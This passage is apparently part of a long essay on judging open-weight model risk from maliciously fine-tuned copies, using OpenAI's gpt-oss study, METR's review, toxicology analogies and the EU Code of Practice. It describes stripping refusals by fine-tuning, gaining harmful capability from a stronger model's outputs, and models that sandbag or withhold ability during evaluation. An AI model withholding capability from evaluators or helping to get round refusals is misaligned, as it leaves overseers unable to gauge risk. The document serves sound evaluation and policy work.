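| Refusals removed | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, browsing | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, browsing, biology data | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| Helpful-only o3, browsing | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Best of the three untuned open models | 76.8 | 74.6 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
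| Human expert baseline | 20 | 80 | 54 | 36.4 |

On the long-form questions, removing refusals accounted for 62.5 points of the 71.5-point gain, or 87%. Browsing and biology data together added the other nine. Someone who compared only the first and last versions might have attributed most of the gain to the attacker's biology training.

The released model rarely refused on the other three tests, so removing refusals could reveal little hidden capability there. The fully trained copy outscored the copy that had only lost its refusals by 8.7 points on tacit knowledge, 5.7 on ProtocolQA and 2.0 on TroubleshootingBench. Nearly all of the 8.7-point gain appeared when browsing was added, and the biology data added just 0.3. The scores don't show how much of the browsing gain came from practice and how much from having a browser, which anyone can connect to the original weights.

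On ProtocolQA, the copy without refusals scored four points below the released model, so the whole procedure's gain is 5.7 points measured from that copy but only 1.7 measured from the released model. The anti-refusal training may have damaged the copy, or the drop may be chance, since four points is about four questions out of 108. The gains from biology data are no easier to distinguish from chance, since the 1.1-point gain on TroubleshootingBench is about half a question out of 52.

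In the study's text, the fully trained copy scores one point above o3 on tacit knowledge, but in its chart the copy scores about one point below. The model card matches the chart. The copy was clearly worse than o3 at troubleshooting.

On a virology test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, copies with more training scored lower. The copy without refusals scored 42.2%, the one with browsing added scored 38.2%, and the one with biology data added as well scored 36.4%. The test has only 101 questions, so these differences may also be due to chance. But an attacker could keep whichever version worked best for each job, so the fully trained copy is not necessarily the most dangerous one that OpenAI made.

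Training did even less for hacking. The released gpt-oss never refused on these tests, so training had no refusals to remove. The tuned copy did slightly better on the professional exercises, but the gain was within the margin of error, and the copy still scored three points below o3. No model succeeded without help in five simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. The tuned copy didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing gave it useful information in only 4%. It failed mostly because it managed time badly, misused its tools, and gave up too soon on approaches that were working, problems that have little to do with security.

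An attacker can also just try more often. Wallace and colleagues fitted their results to a version of the usual pass@k formula:

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)*

The added exponent, α, accounts for repeated attempts failing in the same way. If α were 0.5, a hundred attempts would count as only ten independent ones. Reaching 75% on the professional exercises would take an estimated 367 attempts. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computers could make that many, but someone attacking a live system would probably get noticed first.

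### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to check the method before the release. METR says it could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and that the preliminary results it saw came from a tuned copy of o4-mini, not gpt-oss. It also says OpenAI didn't ask it to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as high-urgency. OpenAI says it adopted nine, though METR's table adds up to eight. METR considers five of the six high-urgency recommendations implemented and the sixth partly addressed.

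One of the urgent recommendations was to separate refusals from inability. METR asked OpenAI for refusal rates before and after tuning, and to specify which failures were refusals. METR counts the published scores for the copy without refusals as part of OpenAI's answer. Without those scores, the 71.5 points could not be split. The problem also affects other outside testers. In a separate pre-release test, SecureBio found a model on par with frontier models at a protein-design task after correcting for refusals, but the model refused so often that SecureBio could analyse little else.

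METR also paid particular attention to ProtocolQA. o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all four of OpenAI's earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA, so this test could plausibly decide whether a model counted as High. An early version of the test had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected it, reran all the models, and added training examples closer to the test.

The sixth urgent recommendation, to publish clear criteria for High capability, remains unresolved. When METR raised it again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, its reasons for choosing them, or how it had registered them. METR's account of the dispute is incomplete because OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove a reference to differences between an earlier draft and the published study.

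Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how close the tuned copy came to them. On ProtocolQA it scored 28.2%, well below the expert baseline of 54%. On the long-form questions it scored more than three times the expert baseline. On tacit knowledge it scored 75.7%, which is between two baselines in the model card, 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile and 80% for the experts' consensus answers. Whether it "passed" depends on which baseline OpenAI uses. OpenAI describes its decision as a holistic judgement, and some judgement is surely necessary, but it could still publish the figures that would count against release.

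### A worst case or a lower bound

The study's title refers to a worst case, and the model card describes the biology tests as measuring the model's upper-bound capabilities. But in the card's section on hacking, OpenAI notes that such results are probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially.

The note is right, and the reason applies equally to biology. Let *C(B, t)* be the highest score that anyone could reach by spending at most *B* on further training, with the methods and data available at time *t*. If a developer spends no more than *B* and its copy scores *s*, then, apart from chance:

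*C(B, t) ≥ s*

To show that the weights are safe to release, the developer needs to know that *C(B, t)* is below the danger threshold. A training run can't establish that by itself, because a better run might have scored higher. *C* can't fall over time, since old methods remain available and nobody can recall the weights.

The developer can argue that *s* is close to *C*, and Wallace and colleagues have some evidence for this. Taking the most common of many answers did not improve the score on the tacit knowledge questions, the one biology test for which they report trying it. For hacking, they tried training on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps. No method raised the score by more than four points. They had not expected a little more reinforcement learning to change gpt-oss's general abilities dramatically, because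 it had already been through a great deal.

These checks make it less likely that a large gain was missed, but one team ran them all with much the same tools, so they could all fail in the same way. Wallace and colleagues list several possible improvements, including more varied training data, more elaborate scaffolds, and further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out for safety.

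It is hard to say how much an attacker would gain by restoring biology data that was filtered out of pretraining. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology sources in gpt-oss's pretraining data but not in o4-mini's, yet the two models did about equally well on biology after the same anti-refusal training. Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker probably couldn't gain much quickly by restoring the data. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because the two models differ in other ways. Where filtering does remove knowledge, a little training can restore it, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they trained their filtered models on biology papers for less than a day.

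Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reviewed the biology results shortly after the release, in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). He thought OpenAI had done a reasonable job for a low or moderate amount of effort, meaning that it hadn't done much research into eliciting biology capabilities in particular. He estimated about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect meet OpenAI's definition of High, and about a 35% chance that o3 would.

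Greenblatt's figure for o3 is a problem for the study's main comparison. The argument is that tuned gpt-oss is weaker than o3, and o3 is below High, so gpt-oss is below High too. If o3 was at High, gpt-oss being slightly weaker is not reassuring. Greenblatt still tentatively supported the release, partly because open weights help safety research, although he expected the release to cause deaths through bioterrorism.

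### How far ahead of attackers the developer is

The usual reply to the lower-bound argument is that few attackers could match OpenAI. The company used the same reinforcement-learning system it uses for its own reasoning models, and assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. If the developer is better at fine-tuning than the attacker, the developer's score could well exceed what the attacker would reach, even though it falls short of the theoretical maximum.

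Outsiders' experience with gpt-oss gives this reply some support. According to *In harmony with gpt-oss*, nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's published tool-use scores for the smaller model, because OpenAI had not disclosed the tools or the software around the model. The researchers succeeded only after working out which tools the model had trained with and rebuilding its native message format. Hosting also affected results. Mowshowitz quotes a tester who found that the larger model scored 35.5% or 40.2% on the same benchmark depending on which company ran it, so many attackers would lose several points before they had trained anything.

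But that obstacle didn't last, because the researchers published their software and the next person doesn't have to repeat the work. Attackers also get many tries, and only the best one matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's copy scores 50 and outside teams' copies average 45, with a standard deviation of 3. Any one team will probably do worse than the developer, but the best copy from a hundred teams would score about 52.5 on average.

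The person who misuses the model also doesn't have to be the one who tuned it. OpenAI's High level in biology concerns help to novices, and a novice could download a copy that someone more skilled had trained. METR mentions a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then releases the weights. OpenAI treated actors with more resources than its assumed attacker as out of scope. This kept the study manageable but excluded one of the more plausible ways for the weights to become dangerous, since the start-up would need no bad intentions.

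Attackers can also benefit from methods and models that appear after an open model's release. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. These are different models, so the rise doesn't measure how much better tuning would improve gpt-oss. But gpt-oss mostly failed at hacking because of poor general skills as an agent, and if developers have since learned to train those skills better, attackers can copy their methods. Attackers can also use newer models to train older ones. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes how an open model can gain harmful capability from a stronger model's apparently harmless answers.

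So the developer's advantage is a good argument about a small group acting soon after the release, but a much weaker one about a state or anyone who uses the same weights two years later.

### More dangerous than what already existed

The comparison with other open models is more reliable, because the study's main shortcut makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Wallace and colleagues tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, so they probably overestimated how much it added to what attackers already had. Even so, the best untuned rival beat the tuned copy on the long-form questions and came within about a point of it on tacit knowledge. The tuned copy led by 4.4 and 7.3 points on the two troubleshooting tests. Greenblatt, who doubted that the tests ruled out High capability, agreed that they were fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss wasn't much better than other open models for this purpose.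 The conference version of the study also draws a relative conclusion, that the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

Relative safety can't be the only standard, though. Mowshowitz describes the danger as a ratchet. Each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, and that model becomes the baseline for the next. If every release adds three points and nobody objects to an increase that small, ten releases add thirty. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say developers should consider absolute risk too.

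### Tests by other groups

Independent researchers have measured the first stage, removing refusals, across many more models. Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap in dangerous capability between the original and modified versions widens with size. Larger models contain more knowledge that refusals can hide, so testing the released version understates their dangerous capability by more.

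*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) applies the attacker's point of view to models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. It assumes an attacker who can fine-tune the weights on public datasets, or leave them unchanged and make predictions from the model's internal activity. A developer who tested only fine-tuned copies could miss the second method.

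Some developers hope to release weights that resist malicious training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that such defences erode as training continues. The attacker chooses how long to train, so the length of the test matters. A developer who stops after 1,000 steps and finds the defence intact has learned little about whether it would survive 5,000. The same paper counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability. An evaluator should apply both conditions, since a copy that complies but has become incoherent provides little evidence of what a more careful attacker could achieve.

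By September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, had recommended that before any release, developers measure a model's performance after adversarial fine-tuning as well as run the more usual tests for misuse.

### The same score for a closed model

A maliciously tuned copy would overstate what users could get from a model that stays on the company's servers. Suppose OpenAI had offered gpt-oss only through a chat window without a browser. On the long-form questions, an ordinary user would have got 0.0%, and someone who evaded the refusals without harming the answers might have got about 62.5%. Only someone able to train the weights could have reached 71.5%. The tuned score would therefore be 71.5 points too high for the first user and about nine too high for the second. On tacit knowledge, where the released model hardly refused, it would be about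 eight points too high for both.

A closed model's users face other limits that the score leaves out. The company can block requests with classifiers, and it can notice and close an account that attempts the same attack hundreds of times. If it discovers that it has underestimated the model, it can add safeguards the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't add safeguards to open weights after release or revoke anyone's access to them.

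The tuned score applies to a thief who gets a closed model's weights. It applies only partly to a customer of a fine-tuning service. The customer chooses the training data, but *A Few Steps Further* points out that the provider can control later training, for example by stopping it early or mixing in examples of refusal.

Mowshowitz wants developers to routinely test fine-tuned copies of closed models. He quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who says that OpenAI once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously, failed to do so, and later quietly dropped the commitment. The risk of theft alone seems reason enough to run the tests, and developers could publish the score of a copy trained only to stop refusing alongside the score of the fully trained copy.

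## From the copy's score to a claim about the original

A developer that has only a tuned copy's score still has to decide how to treat the original. Toxicologists regularly make similar decisions without knowing how well their test animals represent people, and they have standard procedures to account for the uncertainty.

### Dividing by a hundred

The usual procedure starts from the highest dose at which the animals showed no harm, the no-observed-adverse-effect level. Suppose three groups of rats eat a food additive every day for two years, at 10, 50 or 250 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and only the 250 group develops liver damage. The level is then 50. Toxicologists conventionally divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others:

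*50 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.5 milligrams per kilogram per day*

On this basis, a person weighing 60 kilograms could eat up to 30 milligrams a day.

The starting figure is less exact than it looks because it has to be one of the doses tested. Harm might begin just above 50 or only near 250. Small groups also miss uncommon effects. If a dose harms one rat in ten, a group of ten rats will show no harm 35% of the time.

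Toxicologists can replace part of a factor with measurements of how each species handles the substance. They often split the tenfold factor for species differences into about 4 for how the body absorbs, breaks down and removes a chemical, and 2.5 for how strongly the tissues react to it. If measurements show that people clear the additive half as fast as rats, 2 replaces the assumed 4. The total factor becomes 2 × 2.5 × 10 = 50, and the limit rises to 1 milligram per kilogram. The National Academies' *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* (2023) describes a computer method for this, in which researchers model how levels in an animal's tissues change over time, then substitute human organ volumes and blood flows.

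A factor of ten is sometimes far too small. Leist and Hartung (2013), in *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations*, report that ouabain, a plant poison that acts on the heart, blocks its target in people at about a thousandth of the level needed in mice. For bacterial endotoxin, sensitivity may differ a millionfold. If a chemical's harmful dose were 1,000 times lower in people than in mice, dividing the mouse figure by 100 could give a limit ten times too high even for an average person.

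Partly for this reason, companies normally test a drug in both a rodent and a non-rodent, and toxicologists rely on the more sensitive species unless they have evidence that the other is closer to people. In Olson and colleagues' data, tests in rodents missed 57% of the human toxicities and tests in non-rodents missed 37%. If those misses had been unrelated, only 0.57 × 0.37 = 21% of the toxicities would have been missed in both groups. The actual figure was about 30%, so the second species helped less than it would have if the misses were unrelated, because toxicities missed in one group were more likely than average to be missed in the other.

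### Checking a method against known answers

Toxicologists hold newer methods, such as tests on human cells, to a stricter standard. According to the National Academies, developers validating a method should state which decision it is for and whether it will replace an existing test or add to it. They should run it on reference chemicals whose effects are known, and other laboratories should repeat the work.

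Animal tests never went through such a process. Regulators adopted them when nothing better was feasible, and risk assessors still assume that harm in animals predicts harm in people unless evidence shows otherwise. Leist and Hartung object to this double standard. They cite a study of about 5,000 genes involved in inflammation, in which mouse responses to burns, injury and endotoxin were almost uncorrelated with human responses.

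They then argue that there is no reason to expect animals to do better in other fields, because scientists and funders rely on them equally in every field. That reliance shows how widely people trust animal research, but not that animals are equally unreliable for every purpose. Olson and colleagues found that detection rates varied widely between organs, which counts against such a general conclusion.

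The double standard still causes a practical problem, because researchers often judge new methods by whether they match animal results. A cell test that predicted human harm better than rat tests do would be marked wrong wherever it disagreed with them. Developers could make the same mistake with fine-tuned copies. If a company accepts a new tuning method only because it reproduces the old method's scores, it may continue to miss the capabilities the old method missed. A model with a planted capability is a better reference, because its builders know what it can do.

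### Designing a bridging test

A bridging test should give the sibling and the original the same tools and number of attempts. Because the original refuses the most dangerous tasks, a good design approaches those tasks from three directions:

- **Harmless tasks that need the same skills**, such as finding the mistake in a protocol for growing a harmless bacterium. These show the general effects of the tuning, and whether an earlier snapshot lags behind the released one.
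- **Dangerous tasks that the original does not refuse**, such as many hacking exercises and multiple-choice questions about pathogens. These are closer in subject to the tasks that matter.
- **Planted capabilities.** The evaluator hides a known ability in a copy of the original, then applies exactly the tuning that produced the sibling. This shows how much hidden ability the tuning recovers. Applying it to a copy that lacks the ability shows how much it teaches.

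The test needs more tasks than developers usually run. Suppose that on 20% of the tasks, one model succeeds and the other fails. With 400 tasks and one attempt at each, the difference between their scores is uncertain by about ±4.4 percentage points, and halving that uncertainty takes 1,600 tasks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators need fewer tasks if they can see the probability that a model gives each possible word.

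The copy and the original may still differ even when a test finds no statistically significant difference between them. If the measured difference is 3 points and the uncertainty is 8 points either way, the true difference could be as large as 11 points. Regulators of generic drugs address this problem by setting the acceptable difference in advance. The manufacturer typically has to show that blood levels, including the uncertainty in the estimate, are between 80% and 125% of those from the original drug. A developer could likewise decide before testing how large a difference it would accept.

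Evaluators should then check whether the difference is stable across subjects. Here are invented scores for one original and two siblings tuned in different ways:

| Tasks (all figures invented) | Original | Sibling A | Sibling B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 62 | 58 | 58 |
| Programming | 71 | 69 | 69 |
| Protein design | 48 | 45 | 45 |
| Hacking exercises | 55 | 52 | 40 |

Sibling A scores 3 points below the original on average, and sibling B scores 6 points below. If the subjects are a fair sample, the range in which the difference for a new subject should fall is:

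*average difference ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)*

Here *n* is the number of subjects, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between subjects, and *t* is 3.18 for four subjects at the 95% level. For sibling A, the range is about −6 to 0, so adding 3 points to its scores is a reasonable correction. For sibling B, the range is −28 to +16, which is too wide for any single correction. Adding more tasks in the same four subjects would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from variation between subjects. The evaluator would have to test more subjects or find out what went wrong with hacking.

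### Agreement on harmless tasks

Even sibling A's narrow range applies only to subjects like those in the test. Openly dangerous tasks are different because the developer trained the original to refuse them and then tuned the copy to comply.

A fine-tuned copy may still hold back on dangerous tasks. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, one sandbagging model still did so on hacking after being trained on a reasoning task. Fine-tuning can also have narrow effects. For example, training on virology papers might teach a model virology without changing its programming ability. Some side effects appear only when a request is harmful, such as the regret that helpful-only copies expressed after giving dangerous answers.

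Suppose the original is capable of scoring 65 on a set of weapons questions. Tuning adds 5 points to the sibling's ability, but the sibling withholds 15 points' worth, so it scores 55. The two models could still get identical scores on every harmless task, so a bridging test that used only such tasks would not detect this difference.

An evaluator could reduce this risk by ordering tasks from plainly harmless ones to ones the original only just accepts. If the difference between the models' scores widens as the tasks approach the point of refusal, it will probably widen further beyond it. If the difference stays constant, the evaluator has some reason to assume it holds for tasks slightly past that point. Toxicologists take a similar risk when they use the effects of high doses to estimate the effects of doses too low to study.

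### A second way of bringing out the ability

A second elicitation method helps for the same reason as testing on a second species, provided that it fails for different reasons. Demonstration tuning may teach the copy its answers, but grafting can't teach the original, because it steers the model without changing its weights. If both methods give a score near 50, teaching is less likely to explain the copy's result. If the tuned copy scores 60 and the grafted original 45, the developer at least knows there is a 15-point gap to explain.

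The benefit of a second test depends on how much its errors overlap with those of the first. Suppose one method detects 80% of dangerous models and another detects 60%. If their misses are independent, both methods miss only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of dangerous models. If the weaker method misses every model that the stronger one misses, both miss 20%, and the weaker method adds nothing. Errors could overlap if, for example, two copies were made from the same early snapshot, because both would lack whatever the original learned later.

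Using the higher of the two scores, as toxicologists use results from the more sensitive species, also produces more false alarms. If each method independently flags 10% of safe models by mistake, together they will flag 19%.

### From a score of 52 to a probability

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it would score 60 or more when using its full capabilities, and the fine-tuned copy scores 52. To estimate the probability that the original is dangerous, the developer needs to know how often copies of dangerous and safe originals get scores like this. No such records exist, so the figures below are invented. The last two columns show the updated probability that the original is dangerous, starting from 10% or 50%.

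| Sibling's score | Share of dangerous originals | Share of safe originals | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 5% | 70% | 0.07 | 0.8% | 7% |
| 50 to 59 | 15% | 20% | 0.75 | 8% | 43% |
| 60 or more | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% | 89% |

The likelihood ratio for a score of 52 is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A starting probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying those odds by 0.75 gives 0.083, which is a probability of 7.7%. A starting probability of 50% is odds of 1, which become 0.75, a probability of 43%.

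The 10% estimate might suit a small model whose predecessors never came close to the threshold, and the 50% estimate a company's strongest model, if the previous one only just stayed below. The same score from a fine-tuned copy therefore leaves a modest risk for the small model and nearly even odds for the strongest one.

The developer also needs to use the score itself. If it records only that the copy scored below 60, it combines the first two rows, and the ratio falls to 20 ÷ 90 = 0.22. The probabilities then fall to 2.4% and 18%, which are far too low for a copy that came within eight points of 60.

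Using the copy's score, rather than recording only that it passed, could change whether a developer adds safeguards. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards would be 20 times as bad as adding them to a safe one. Safeguards are then worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. A developer that initially put that probability at 10% would still be above the threshold after using the score, but would fall below it and not add safeguards if it recorded only a pass.

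A second method could lower these probabilities further. Suppose it gave a clean result with a likelihood ratio of 0.25. If its errors were unrelated to the first method's, the combined ratio would be 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, which would reduce a starting probability of 10% to 2% and one of 50% to 16%. If its errors were the same as the first method's, the probabilities would stay at 8% and 43%, where the first result left them.

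### Why scores have no factor of ten

A developer without these likelihood ratios might instead require the sibling to score well below the threshold, say by 15 points, but nobody knows how wide this margin should be. To show with 95% confidence that a margin fails in at most 5% of cases, the developer would need to test 59 independent pairs of siblings and originals without a failure. Ten pairs without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

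The developer would also have to know what each original can really do, which is mostly possible only when someone has planted the ability. Experiments with planted abilities give no consistent figure, because fine-tuning recovered nearly all of the ability in models with simple password locks but much less in some models built to be more resistant. A margin wide enough to cover every case could make it impossible to clear any capable model.

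Test scores also lack a natural scale, unlike doses of a chemical, where a tenth of the dose always contains a tenth as much of the chemical. Ten points on a test might represent a few textbook questions or the one step that has always stopped amateurs from making a weapon, and what they represent can differ from test to test.

A safety margin in attempts or money would be easier to apply across different tests. A developer could require the copy to stay below the threshold even with ten times an attacker's expected number of attempts or tuning budget. This factor of ten would also be a convention. Toxicology's tenfold safety factors began the same way, and researchers only later compared them with data.

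### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act sets obligations for companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's section on severe risks. Companies that sign the Code agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example fine-tuning, to minimize the risk that they underestimate the model's capabilities or that the model deceives them. This elicitation must at least match the skill of the relevant attackers and the tools the model will have in use.

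These requirements mostly address the risk of underestimating a model. The AI Security Institute likewise presents its protocol for elicitation experiments mainly as a way to avoid underestimates. The Code also requires evaluations to have internal and external validity, which should rule out a score that comes mainly from what fine-tuning taught the copy, but it gives no method for telling whether fine-tuning taught a capability or revealed one the original already had.

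The Code also requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible under-elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Accounting for past accuracy requires evidence of predictive validity, but the Code gives no number and requires only that the margin be "appropriate". The example company framework that METR (2025) drafted based on the Code also calls for "appropriate safety margins".

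Signatories to the Code must report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, how they elicited each model's capabilities and how its scores compare across versions. A company that tested both a helpful-only copy and the final model would have to describe the comparison, which public system cards usually leave out. But the Code doesn't clearly require a company to test both versions on the same tasks, and the public may see only a summary of the report.

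The Code lets a company skip some work, including outside evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must not score higher than the assessed model on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that add no material risk. The exemption also doesn't apply if the company foresees a materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or knows of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

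Toxicologists use a similar method, called *read-across*, to fill a gap in the data on one chemical with results from another. The National Academies warn that a similar structure is only a starting point, because one chemical feature can change the toxicity dramatically, so toxicologists also compare how the body processes the two substances. The equivalent risk for models is that a new one scores lower because it refuses or sandbags more. To reduce this risk, companies must run the benchmarks under the Code's ordinary evaluation rules, which include elicitation.

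The Code sets these conditions for relying on one model's assessment to judge another. It has no equivalent test for relying on a tuned copy to judge the original, although the inference is much the same. Anthropic expected Mythos 5 and its earlier helpful-only copy to be broadly similar. Benchmark comparisons like these would have made that expectation easier to assess.

Under the Code, internal and external evaluation teams should get adequate access to a model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists", so a company that never makes such a version has none to share. The National Academies describe a similar gap in chemical regulation, where officials sometimes left out unstudied substances, in effect treating them as harmless.

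After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. With this access, evaluators can run the harmless part of a bridging test without the company's help. The company can normally delay publication of the results by at most 30 business days.

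Charnock and colleagues have tried to make "adequate access" more concrete by proposing three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | What it adds for judging a sibling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helpful-only versions, earlier snapshots, written reasoning, and classifiers that evaluators can switch off | Comparing existing versions |
| 2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and the probabilities of possible words | Making a second sibling by a different method |
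| 3 | Full access to internal activity, and control over what fine-tuning rewards | Grafting, and looking for signs of sandbagging |

They consider the first level the minimum under the Code and the second the current state of the art, but acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. Outsiders would need at least the second level to check a developer's tuning for themselves. That level is also useful for estimating what customers could do with a fine-tuning service.

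Deeper access carries risks because an evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model, and evaluators' training data could help attackers if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and limiting each person's access.

Outside evaluators also have limited time. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A longer period has a drawback, because the company may keep training the model and release a version that differs from the one evaluators studied. A short bridging test on the final weights would show whether the earlier results still apply.

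Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that access alone isn't enough, because companies also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. For a tuned copy, such decisions would include which snapshot to start from, which examples to train on, and how many failed elicitation attempts to make before concluding that an ability is absent.

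The European Commission is still working out who should do this checking. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes a planned system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. In November, the Commission published a *Call for participants* inviting experts to a January 2027 workshop on giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. One question for the workshop is what access would be appropriate.

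OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, which may have to be a separate copy, so that the results approximate what the relevant attacker could get. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since rewritten, testers had to test models without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training and consider the fine-tuning that a realistic attacker could do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level. The Future of Life Institute used the Code's requirements as its standard when it compared what developers reported about elicitation.
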